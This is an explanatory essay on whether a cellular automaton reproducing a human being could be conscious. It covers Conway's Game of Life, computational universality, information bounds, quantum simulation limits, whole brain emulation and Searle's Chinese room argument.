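# Could a Cellular Automaton That Reproduces a Human Being Be Conscious? Rules, Meaning and Experience

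## Cellular automata, and what the question asks

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a finite number of states, with a single rule that determines every cell's next state from the current states of the cells near it. Scientists use cellular automata to model turbulence, the growth of cities and much else. Philosophers of mind use them to ask what a mind needs. Suppose that a large enough grid, with the right starting pattern, reproduced everything physics can describe about one living human being. Some philosophers think the result would be a person, while others think it would be mere symbol shuffling, without meaning or experience.

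### The grid and its rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines a cellular automaton by its lattice, states, neighbourhood and update rule. The lattice of cells may have any number of dimensions. At each time step, each cell is in exactly one of a finite set of states. Only the nearby cells in its neighbourhood can directly affect it. The update rule is a function from the states in the neighbourhood to the cell's next state, and all cells normally follow it at the same moment.

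The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first such system, on a suggestion from his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, because he wanted a simple world in which a machine could copy itself. His cells had 29 states. The best-known cellular automaton has two. John Conway invented it at Cambridge, and Martin Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced it to the readers of *Scientific American*. The Game of Life, or just Life, runs on an endless square grid. A cell is on or off, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. Write N for the number of those eight that are on. Then:

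- an off cell comes on if N is exactly 3, and otherwise stays off;
- an on cell stays on if N is 2 or 3;
- an on cell goes off if N is 0 or 1, or if N is 4 or more.

A cell and its eight neighbours can have 2⁹ = 512 different arrangements of on and off, so one could also write the rule as a table of 512 lines, each ending in "on" or "off". The Life world has no physical laws beyond that table. It also has no players and no element of chance, so each generation is completely determined by the one before.

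All births and deaths in a move happen at the same time, so a newborn counter must not influence other births and deaths in that move. Gardner's readers played with counters on a board, and he passed on Conway's advice to mark every death and birth before removing anything.

The blinker is the simplest pattern that changes and then returns to its original form. It starts as three on cells in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three on cells, so they come on. The row is now vertical. The same rules make it horizontal again on the next step, and it keeps alternating for ever.

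The glider does something stranger. Below are five successive steps in the same sixteen squares, with O for an on cell.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the third row each have only one neighbour on, so they go off. The other three have two or three and stay on. The left-hand cell of the second row and the cell below the middle of the third row are off but have exactly three neighbours on, so they come on. After two steps the five cells form a mirror image of the original shape. After four the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right. Gardner gives its speed as a quarter of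 the "speed of light", Conway's name for one cell per step. Nothing on the grid can exceed one cell per step, because a cell responds only to the cells that touch it.

The cells have only switched on and off where they are, like spectators who stand up and sit down as a wave goes round a stadium. Only one square is on at both step 0 and step 4, and it was off at step 3, but the pattern persists. If a grid could contain a human being, that human being would be a pattern in the same sense as the glider.

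### Why anyone would look for a mind in a grid

Gliders can also carry signals. A glider can stand for a 1, and a gap in a regular stream of gliders for a 0. A pattern called the Gosper gun emits one glider every 30 steps. Two gliders that meet in the right alignment destroy each other, so if a gun fires across the path of a data stream, its gliders get through only where the data stream has a gap. This turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, which makes the arrangement a NOT gate, one of the elementary parts of a computer. Conway proved that Life can compute by showing that Life patterns can store data, carry it from place to place and pass it through a full set of such gates. He published the proof in 1982.

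These parts are enough to build a universal computer. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and a finite table determines what it writes, which way it moves, what internal state it enters, and whether it halts. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as input and works out what that machine would do. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* defines a cellular automaton as universal if it can contain a system that computes anything a Turing machine can. Given enough space and time, Life can therefore run any program that a laptop can.

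Enthusiasts have since built the machines. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a small Turing machine that Paul Rendell made out of Life patterns in 2000 and the universal one he made in 2010. The universal machine has 13 internal states and 8 symbols. Each of its memory cells is a loop that holds up to eight gliders, which take 240 steps to go round. The tape consists of compartments whose walls are streams of gliders, and up to three more gliders bounce between the walls as data. In a later version, moving patterns build more compartments as the machine runs, so the tape has no fixed end. LifeWiki also lists a 32-bit processor with 15 registers, from December 2024.

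The brain is a physical system, and the physical Church–Turing thesis holds, roughly, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process. Life can contain a universal Turing machine, so some starting pattern in Life simulates a given brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in machines, makes the stronger claim that, for anyone who accepts the thesis, the brain does nothing that a Turing machine cannot also do. This follows if "does" covers only how the brain turns inputs and present states into outputs and later states, but if it also covers producing the taste of coffee, the claim assumes what is in dispute.

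People who spend time with Life have often been less cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Conway as saying that a big enough random Life space would probably eventually produce "intelligent, self-reproducing animals", and the physicist Andrew Ilachinski as imagining organisms there that might be sentient. Neither remark comes with an argument. Universality means that a suitable pattern exists for any computation, but it doesn't settle whether such patterns would arise on their own or whether a creature that computes intelligently also feels.

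### The thought experiment

We stipulate the pattern in this thought experiment, so we don't need to ask what would evolve. Suppose that a woman is drinking coffee and thinking about Paris, and that a cellular automaton meets the following conditions.

1. It has one fixed rule, the same for every cell. The rule need not be Conway's. If some other rule suits physics better, universality means that a Life pattern could still compute what the other grid would do.
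2. Its starting configuration encodes the complete physical description of the woman's body at one moment, along with enough of her surroundings for her to live in: air, a chair, the cup.
3. A single code, settled in advance, links configurations of the grid to physical states, and at each later time the grid's configuration stands for a state that physics allows her to have reached by then. (If physics is partly a matter of chance, the grid follows one of the permitted courses.)
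4. The grid then actually runs.

In this report, "the replica" means the running pattern, and "the host" means whatever physically does the updating. The host could be an array of real cells that switch on and off, an ordinary computer, or a person with pencil and paper.

The fourth condition seems obvious, but some people reject it. The LessWrong forum post *time panpsychism and substrate independence* makes what it calls a "bold claim" that continuing to run the automaton makes no difference, because the rule and the starting pattern already determine every later step mathematically. On the usual understanding, the steps have to happen somewhere, and the question is about a grid in which they do.

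The conditions also mean that nobody can find out whether the replica is conscious by asking. If the woman remarks that the coffee is bitter, a grid that follows the same course encodes movements of tongue, lips and air that make up the same remark. If someone in the replica's surroundings asks whether it is conscious, it gives the answer the woman would have given. Those who think the replica is a person and those who think it is only cells changing state, without experience, predict the same words.

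### McCarthy's computers

People began using Life for philosophy early on. By the end of 1975 the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy had written a short note, *The "Life" cellular automaton*, in which he proposed Conway's grid as a "simplified model of the world as a whole". His example is a computer made of Life patterns, with Life's own rule in its program. A strip of data can also list the cells outside the strip that were on at the start, and the computer can work out the strip's own starting cells from the code used to store the data. Such a machine could in principle work out the state of its world at any time, but it runs so slowly compared with that world that it can never predict its own future.

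McCarthy then puts several of these computers in one grid and gives them goals that require them to communicate, cooperate and compete. Although each has the law of its world and the full initial configuration, he thinks it evident that to act effectively each will have to attribute beliefs and purposes to the others, and to form theories about how those beliefs arise and affect action. It may not be useful or easy for the computers, or for us, to work out how the beliefs reduce to 0s and 1s. He concludes that the puzzle about how mental qualities relate to physical states comes up even in the most determinate physical system one can imagine.

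The note makes a good case that talk of beliefs would still be useful to someone who knew everything about the cells. But a chess player may find it useful to say that her computer "wants" to trade queens and still deny that it wants anything. In a later paper, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy lists six reasons for attributing beliefs to programs and says that all of them come from limits on what we can observe, calculate and understand. Someone who thinks the grid is only symbols could accept all six. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later gave Life much more importance than McCarthy did. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018), he says that every philosophy student should know the game intimately.

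### Meaning and experience

In the 1979 paper, McCarthy attributes mental qualities "separately from each other" rather than bundling them into one concept of mind. He is willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, such as "the room is too cold", but hardly anyone would infer that the thermostat feels chilly. Treating the replica the same way splits the question of whether it has a mind into two: whether its states mean anything, and whether there is anything it is like to be the replica.

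*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, apart from what the symbols mean. Life's rule is purely syntactic. It turns an off cell on when exactly three neighbours are on, whether the pattern around it is part of a blinker, a prime-number program or a woman in a chair.

*Semantics* is what symbols or states mean or refer to. In Rendell's machine, a certain arrangement of gliders means a certain symbol on the tape because Rendell designed it that way. A different designer could have used the same gliders for something else.

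Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, which has no special connection to intending. The woman's thought is about Paris, seemingly without needing a designer's key, whereas the gliders seem to need one. The question of meaning is whether the replica's matching state is also about Paris, or about anything, apart from the code an outsider uses to read the grid. John Searle uses his Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for symbols he doesn't understand, to argue that following such rules is never enough for meaning.

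*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when she tastes the bitterness of the coffee. The coffee's chemistry and her saying "bitter" don't count as experience, because one can describe both without mentioning how anything tastes. The question of experience is whether the replica tastes anything.

*Computational functionalism*, a popular theory, implies that the answer to both questions is yes. Functionalism in general defines a mental state by its causal role. Pain, on this view, is whatever state injury tends to cause and that tends to cause wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant roles are computational, so anything that runs the right computation is in pain, whatever it is made of. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey, gives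 the familiar picture of the mind as software and the brain as hardware. Functionalism doesn't entail the computational version, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* attributes much confusion in the literature to conflating the two. A functionalist could hold that no computation captures pain's causal role, and so deny that the grid is in pain.

One can also accept a functional account of belief but reject a functional account of experience. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a robot whose head contains a crowd of tiny agents, each doing part of the work that neurons do in a person. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* reports that Block thought it implausible to call such a system phenomenally conscious, even if it copied the brain's functions very precisely. The philosophical zombie separates function from experience by definition, since it functions exactly as a human does but has no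 experience. These cases rest on intuition, and a committed functionalist will say that the intuition is wrong. But they show that "its states mean something" and "it feels something" are different claims that need different support.

Not everyone agrees that the answers can differ. In a December 1999 mailing-list discussion of whether Life could support conscious beings, Gisle Tangenes wrote that believing anything presupposes being conscious (preserved in Standish 1999, *Re: The Game of Life*). If so, a replica without experience would have no beliefs, and neither would the thermostat. But the claim that meaning depends on experience in this way needs its own argument. Searle makes separate claims about meaning and experience, and a reader could accept either and reject the other. The Chinese room argument concerns understanding. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle says that processes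 among neurons cause conscious states, which are themselves higher-level features of the brain.

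## Whether a grid could hold a complete physical description of a human

Each cell has only finitely many states, so the replica needs a finite description of the woman with her coffee. It also needs a rule that updates that description correctly over time. The size of the description depends heavily on what counts as complete.

### From neurons to atoms

A neuroscientist might describe a person's brain as a network of cells that fire or stay silent. A chemist would want the concentrations of substances inside those cells, and a physicist the position and velocity of every atom. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap for copying a particular brain into software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the storage and computing power such descriptions would require. The table gives their rough figures for six of the eleven levels of detail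 they distinguish, with storage converted into bits. The figures cover the brain alone, running at its normal speed.

| Level | What the description lists | Storage (bits) | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 6×10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 8×10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| Metabolites | 100 concentrations in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 8×10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
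| Proteins | 1,000 concentrations in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 8×10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | type, position, velocity and state of 10²⁵ molecules | 2.5×10²⁷ | 10⁴³ |
| Quantum state | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer if only some molecules matter | quantum bits | no estimate |

As the description gets more detailed, the processing required grows much faster than the storage. At the single-molecule level, each molecule takes only 31 bytes to store, but the program has to update it 10¹⁵ times for every second of the woman's life.

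The replica also needs her body. A 70 kg man contains about 6.7×10²⁷ atoms, according to the Davidson Institute, the educational arm of Israel's Weizmann Institute. At 31 bytes per atom, describing his body takes about 1.7×10³⁰ bits. A memory that stored one bit per silicon atom would need a little under 80 tonnes of silicon.

A coarser description might be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom want an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics, rather than a simulation that only matches its outward results. They think this can work without modelling every atom if the brain has *scale separation*, meaning that processes at one scale depend little on the details of processes at a much smaller scale. Computers have scale separation, since one can predict what their logic gates will do without following each electron. Nobody has established whether the brain has it, or at what level.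 In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants favoured a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolites, and two thought that the states or locations of protein complexes might be necessary at first.

Randal Koene, one of the poll's participants, complained that the workshop's report dealt almost entirely with acquiring data about the brain's structure, in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). The report did not explicitly tackle system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does, which he considers fundamental to determining how much detail an emulation needs.

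The thought experiment avoids this dispute by describing the human at the lowest physical level. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that a quantum simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly succeed even if consciousness depends on quantum effects, though they expect that far less detail would be enough. The extra detail is useful for the philosophical question because it rules out the objection that the replica lacks experience only because its builder left out some chemistry.

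Standard physics gives an atom's position as a real number with endless digits, which a grid has to round. Tiny errors grow in a chaotic system, and even three neurons can form one, so the replica would drift away from the original woman. But the replica only has to follow a course that physics permits. Real brains are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if the rounding error is smaller than the noise, the result is practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

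### The Bekenstein bound

Physics also gives a reason to think that a finite description could be complete, with no rounding at all. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy, and therefore the information, of anything with a given energy and size. He defends the limit against supposed counterexamples in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* For a system of total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the entropy S satisfies

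S ≤ 2πER/ħc

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. E includes the energy locked up in mass, so for a body at rest one can put E = mc². Dividing by ln 2 converts the entropy into bits:

I ≤ 2πcRm/(ħ ln 2)

For 70 kg within a radius of 1 metre, this comes to

I ≤ (2π × 3.00×10⁸ × 1 × 70)/(1.055×10⁻³⁴ × 0.693) ≈ 1.8×10⁴⁵ bits.

The original argument starts with lowering an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view and the black hole's entropy rises. If the object could hold more entropy than the limit allows, total entropy could fall, which would break an extended version of the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein maintains that nobody now disputes the limit for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. The word "complete" matters because several of the counterexamples he examines leave out part of the mass, such as the walls that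 confine some light. A woman breathing in a room isn't isolated, so the calculation should include the room. If the woman, air and furniture have a total mass of one tonne and fit within a radius of 3 metres, the limit is about 8×10⁴⁶ bits.

A related limit, the holographic bound, depends only on the size of the region and allows about 1.7×10⁷⁰ bits for a sphere of radius 1 metre. Bekenstein notes in *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics* that the bound based on energy is far tighter for everyday objects.

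Even the tighter figure is a very loose upper limit. It allows nearly 3×10¹⁷ bits for each atom in her body, compared with the 248 bits in 31 bytes. It is so high because it covers every state that anything of her mass and size could be in, including a ball of hot radiation. The bound guarantees that a finite number of bits is enough, but it doesn't estimate how many a living body uses. Storing all 1.8×10⁴⁵ bits at one bit per silicon atom would take about a thousandth of the Moon's mass in silicon.

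### Physics from simple cells

Besides holding a person's state at one moment, the grid needs a rule that changes that state as physics would. The best worked example comes from fluids, even though they look smooth and continuous, unlike a grid.

In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau described a *lattice gas*, a cellular automaton on a triangular grid in which every cell has six neighbours. At most one particle can travel in each of the six directions from a cell, so a cell has 2⁶ = 64 possible states. At each step every particle moves to the next cell along its direction. Particles that meet there may scatter. For example, two that collide head-on leave in opposite directions along a line at 60 degrees to their original path. Collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum.

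Each particle moves in jerks along straight lines. But averaged over thousands of cells, the density and speed of the flow follow, to a good approximation, the Navier–Stokes equations that engineers use for real fluids. This result depends on the shape of the grid. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid also conserved particles and momentum, but even at large scales it flowed differently along the grid than across it. A grid with six directions is enough to remove this defect.

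The lattice gas shows that smooth behaviour on a large scale can come from cells that have only a few states. Ilachinski, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds such models of turbulence particularly impressive because simple finite rules are capable of "exactly reproducing continuum system behavior on the macroscale". "Exactly" is too strong, since the match holds only for slow flows and for averages over large regions.

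Some people think grids might describe nature more directly than equations do. The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli argued in 1984 that ordinary simulation is at least three steps removed from the world, because scientists turn physics into differential equations, divide the equations into small increments of space and time, and then round off the numbers. A cellular automaton would avoid this indirect route. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreed derivation of today's continuous physics from cellular automata.

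To describe atoms, the grid must reproduce quantum mechanics, which physicists model on grids using *quantum cellular automata*. Each cell holds a small quantum system, which can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of its basic states. Neighbouring cells can also become entangled, so that only a joint description captures their state. The update is still local and follows the same reversible kind of law as quantum mechanics. At scales much larger than a cell, some quantum cellular automata reproduce the Dirac equation, which describes a freely moving electron. Quantum cellular automata are not cellular automata in the sense used so far, because a cell in superposition isn't in exactly one of a finite set of states.

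### Bell's theorem and the cost of quantum simulation

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved a theorem that makes it very hard to believe that an ordinary grid, with definite states and a local rule, underlies quantum mechanics. In the simplest version, two particles leave a common source for distant laboratories. In each laboratory an experimenter chooses one of two measurements and gets +1 or −1.

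Suppose that each particle carries a fixed answer to each measurement, a and a′ for one particle, b and b′ for the other. Now consider

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is then 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, so its average can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, about 2.83. In 2015 a team in Delft measured 2.42 with detectors more than a kilometre apart, too far for light to travel between them before the measurements were finished.

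If the world's own physics were a deterministic grid whose neighbouring cells were neighbouring places, no influence could travel faster than one cell per step, and the limit of 2 would apply. Bell's proof also assumes that the experimenters' choices are independent of the properties the particles carry. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who has developed a cellular automaton interpretation of quantum mechanics, rejects that assumption. In a deterministic world, the choices and those properties both follow from the same distant past, so they may be correlated.

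Physicists have used light that left quasars billions of years ago to choose the measurements, and the results still exceeded the limit. 't Hooft can reply that the correlation goes back further still. This is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because if hidden correlations can link any choice to the thing it tests, a sceptic could use them to dismiss a randomised drug trial.

The replica doesn't depend on 't Hooft being right. A grid that *simulates* quantum physics can store the joint state of both particles in one place and take as many steps as needed between one simulated moment and the next. If the simulated woman ran Bell's experiment in her laboratory, she would get results above 2.

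The difficulty is the amount of memory or time required. A general quantum state of n particles, each with two basic states, takes 2ⁿ complex numbers to write down. For 300 particles that is about 2×10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the woman has more than 10²⁷ atoms. The Bekenstein bound limits the number of states a measurement could tell apart to 2 raised to the power 1.8×10⁴⁵, but a general quantum state assigns a complex number to each of them. A grid of 1.8×10⁴⁵ two-state cells could hold such a state if the cells were quantum, but not if they were ordinary. Adding up the possible histories one at a time saves memory, but the running time then grows exponentially instead.

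Where quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, the program can either pick one outcome with a random number or carry all of them forward. If it carries them all forward, the grid will come to hold many versions of the woman, which differ in details such as whether she has spilled the coffee.

Quantum mechanics exponentially increases the resources needed for the complete replica, but they remain finite and Life's grid is infinite, so quantum mechanics does not make the replica impossible in principle.

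### Claims that no computer could do it

A deeper objection is that some physics may be uncomputable, in which case no grid of any size could simulate it. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Suppose an algorithm captured everything a human mathematician could prove. If she knew the algorithm was sound, she could see that its Gödel sentence was true. But the algorithm can't prove that sentence, so it didn't capture everything she could prove. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computation, and that the brain must therefore use uncomputable physics. He suggests that this physics is involved in the collapse of quantum superpositions, which gravity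 might cause. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons.

Most logicians reject the first half of the argument. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the algorithm describing her own reasoning is sound. It might be millions of pages long, and she makes mistakes, so there's no reason to think she could know this. The physical half also faces objections. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions of the relevant kind in a warm brain would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and obtained much longer times, though still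 shorter than a neuron's firing. Even longer-lasting superpositions wouldn't be enough for Penrose, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable.

If Penrose were right about the brain, the grid could not copy the woman perfectly, because the replica would depart from every course that physics allows her. His argument implies that the thought experiment is impossible, so it doesn't support the view that the grid could copy her completely and still feel nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom don't need the brain to be fully computable for their own project. They assume only that any uncomputable aspects of the brain have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour, and they suggest that attempts at emulation would reveal whether this assumption is false.

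The physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with two colleagues, draw on Gödel in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) to argue that no algorithm could simulate our universe. They divide a complete theory into a computable part and a further layer containing a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true even where no formal proof exists. On their account, an algorithm can reproduce at most the computable part, so any simulation would be incomplete. Castanet's *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* presented this as a mathematical proof. The Brighter Side of News' *Physicists just debunked the idea that we’re living in a simulation* includes certain microscopic states of black holes among the suggested examples of uncomputable facts.

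*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a paper by an independent author, replies that incompleteness limits what one can know about a system, not what the system can do. For example, because the Game of Life can contain a universal computer, no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Yet anyone with a board and counters can work out the next step. A host that runs the grid needs only to do the same at each step, without proving anything about the pattern's whole future.

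Redden accepts that the conclusion would change if the laws of nature relied on hypercomputation, meaning processes that compute what no Turing machine can. Faizal and his colleagues haven't shown that they do. They define their extra layer as non-algorithmic, but they would need separate evidence that nature contains it. Even if it governed the insides of black holes, it's hard to see what difference it would make to a woman in a chair.

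Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, raises a different objection, about energy. He estimates the requirements for simulating the visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He finds that all of them are physically impossible to meet or astronomically large, and concludes that a universe like ours could not simulate ours. His argument does not address whether physics is computable, and simulating a single room would take much less energy than simulating the Earth. But it does give reason to be cautious about assuming that someone could build a computer to run such a simulation.

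### What people have simulated so far

Existing simulations are still far from reproducing a human being. In late 2025 a team from Japan's University of Electro-Communications and the Allen Institute in Seattle used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. By Sandberg and Bostrom's count, a human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons and nearly 40,000 times as many connections. The model divides neurons into compartments, so it belongs at the electrophysiology level in the table. The team built it from general data about mouse brains, so it doesn't copy any one mouse.

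Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues have simulated the complete division cycle, about 105 minutes long, of a bacterium whose genome had been reduced to fewer than 500 genes. Their method resembles a cellular automaton with chance added, because it divides space into small cubes and molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and react inside them. The simulation doesn't follow individual atoms, and a human body contains tens of trillions of cells, nearly all far more complicated than this bacterium.

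### What would be doing the work

"A grid that reproduces a human" could mean machines that work in very different ways.

In a *direct grid*, the grid's own rule acts as the woman's physics. Neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring places in her room, as they do in a lattice gas. A nerve impulse is a pattern that moves across a region of the grid, and each stage produces the next through the cells in between. Because of Bell's theorem, an ordinary direct grid that takes a fixed number of steps for each simulated moment can't reproduce all her quantum physics. It could still simulate her molecules classically, and a quantum cellular automaton could avoid the restriction.

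With a *computer in the grid*, the cells form a machine like Rendell's, which runs a program that models her. The grid's rule could be Conway's, which has nothing in common with the chemistry of neurons. The program stores her neurons as numbers in memory. Two neurons that touch in her head may be far apart on the machine's tape, and the same read/write unit updates both. Where one neuron in her brain would directly excite another, the machine reads a number, looks up an instruction and writes a new number somewhere else.

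Either grid can run on different hosts. In an array of real cells, each cell has its own mechanism, and all of them respond directly to their neighbours at the same time. An ordinary computer keeps a list of the cells' states and works through it. A person with pencil and paper does the same, but every change in the grid depends on that person reading the marks, remembering the rule and being willing to carry on. At one operation per second, they would take about 32 billion years to work through one second of the woman's brain activity, even at the level of spiking neurons.

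Computational functionalists have little reason to treat these arrangements differently, provided each runs the right computation. Someone who thinks a mind depends on which physical parts affect which others might accept that a grid built directly from physical cells has a mind, but deny this of a grid that a clerk computes with a pencil.

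## Searle's argument that symbol rules do not produce meaning

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Using general information about restaurants, the program can answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Enthusiasts said that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment meant to apply to every program, however good.

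### The Chinese room

Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines that people lock him in a room and do the following.

1. They give him a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English, which tell him what characters to hand back.
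4. Without telling him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

He also answers questions about stories in English, and the two sets of answers look equally good from outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. If that doesn't make him understand Chinese, he argues, it doesn't make a computer understand it either.

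Searle argues against what he calls *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program really understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He doesn't object to scientists using computers as tools for studying the mind. He is more cautious about the second claim of strong AI than the first. He thinks the Chinese room suggests, but doesn't demonstrate, that his understanding of English has nothing to do with running a program.

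The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists several forerunners of Searle's argument. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a person could walk into it, as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game" (1961), 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as the neurons firing in one brain, and asked whether it was plausible that the nation would then be in pain.

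### Three premises and a conclusion

Searle restated the argument for *Scientific American* in 1990, in an article that MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015) excerpts at length. It now had three premises, which he called axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.

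Searle concludes that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds. That is, having a mind doesn't consist in running a program, and running one doesn't guarantee a mind.

The story of the room supports the third premise, because the man has all the syntax he needs for a conversation in Chinese and still doesn't know what any of it means. But Searle also says that this premise is at one level true by definition, and elsewhere in the article he calls it a logical truth. If so, the room only illustrates the premise, and anyone who thinks the right kind of syntax might amount to meaning will reject the definition. If the premise depends on the story instead, it is only as strong as the inference that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't.

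Searle has another argument for the third premise, which doesn't depend on the man's ignorance. He supposes that undetectable Chinese thinking really is going on in the room. The man gets bored and reads the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct rather than another, he says, so they have no meaning of their own. He later argued that even syntax depends on an observer. A defender of the grid can reply that its code must be fixed in advance and work at every later step, and that few rival readings would pass that test.

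Searle concludes only that nothing thinks *just because* it runs a certain program, a more modest claim than many summaries suggest. He doesn't claim to have shown that a computer cannot think, since brains think and he accepts that a brain can be described as running any number of programs. He regards the question of whether only brains can think as "up for grabs". Even if he is right, the replica might understand Chinese, though not merely because its cells follow their rule.

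Concluding that the replica understands nothing requires a further claim about what the host is made of, which Searle made in 1980. He wrote that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff" for intentionality, because only something with the same causal powers as a brain can have it. He allowed that Martians with brains of some other material might have those powers. The Chinese room doesn't show which materials have them, because it is about what a program adds to a man whose brain already does.

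### Stones in a desert

Searle took the example of a computer made from stones and toilet paper from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had shown in detail how to build one. The man in the room could likewise work with stones, in an endless desert marked out in squares. A stone in a square would mean "on" and bare sand would mean "off". He would know only Conway's rule, and would update the whole desert by hand, one step after another, without ever tiring, dying or making a mistake.

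Suppose the stones encode the replica of a woman who speaks Chinese, along with her chair, her coffee and a friend. The friend asks her, in Chinese, whether she has ever been to Paris. After a period far longer than the age of the universe, the stones encode the air vibrations that make up her answer.

Unlike the man in Searle's room, the man in the desert never handles Chinese characters. The friend's question exists only as an encoding of pressure waves in air, spread over a vast number of squares, and nobody passes anything in or out. A fluent Chinese speaker would understand every question in Searle's room, but in the desert he would understand no more than Searle, and could work for a billion years without suspecting that anyone was talking. The man's failure to follow the conversation shows only that moving the stones gives him no access to what they encode, so it can't show that no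 one in the grid speaks Chinese.

The desert case strengthens Searle's argument in one respect. Schank's programs contained information about restaurants, and one might suspect that this information gave them some understanding. The neighbour rule contains no such information, so if the argument works here, adding detail to a program will not defeat it. But the Chinese room was persuasive largely because Searle, imagining himself as the man inside, could report that he understood nothing, and the same report from the man in the desert is much weaker evidence.

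What the rulebook describes also matters. Cutrona (2005), in *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room*, compares two rulebooks that would produce equally convincing answers. To write one, the programmers put a Chinese speaker called Zhang in the room and record Zhang's reply to every possible sequence of messages, returning Zhang to the same starting state before each trial. They arrange the results in a branching table, so Searle only has to find the right branch and copy out the reply. If any of 15,000 characters might arrive in each millisecond, the table needs about 10⁴¹⁷⁶ branches for one second of conversation, far more than the roughly 10⁷⁹ hydrogen atoms in the visible universe. Cutrona finds nothing in the table that could be called understanding, and agrees with Searle that giving the right answers isn't enough to show it.

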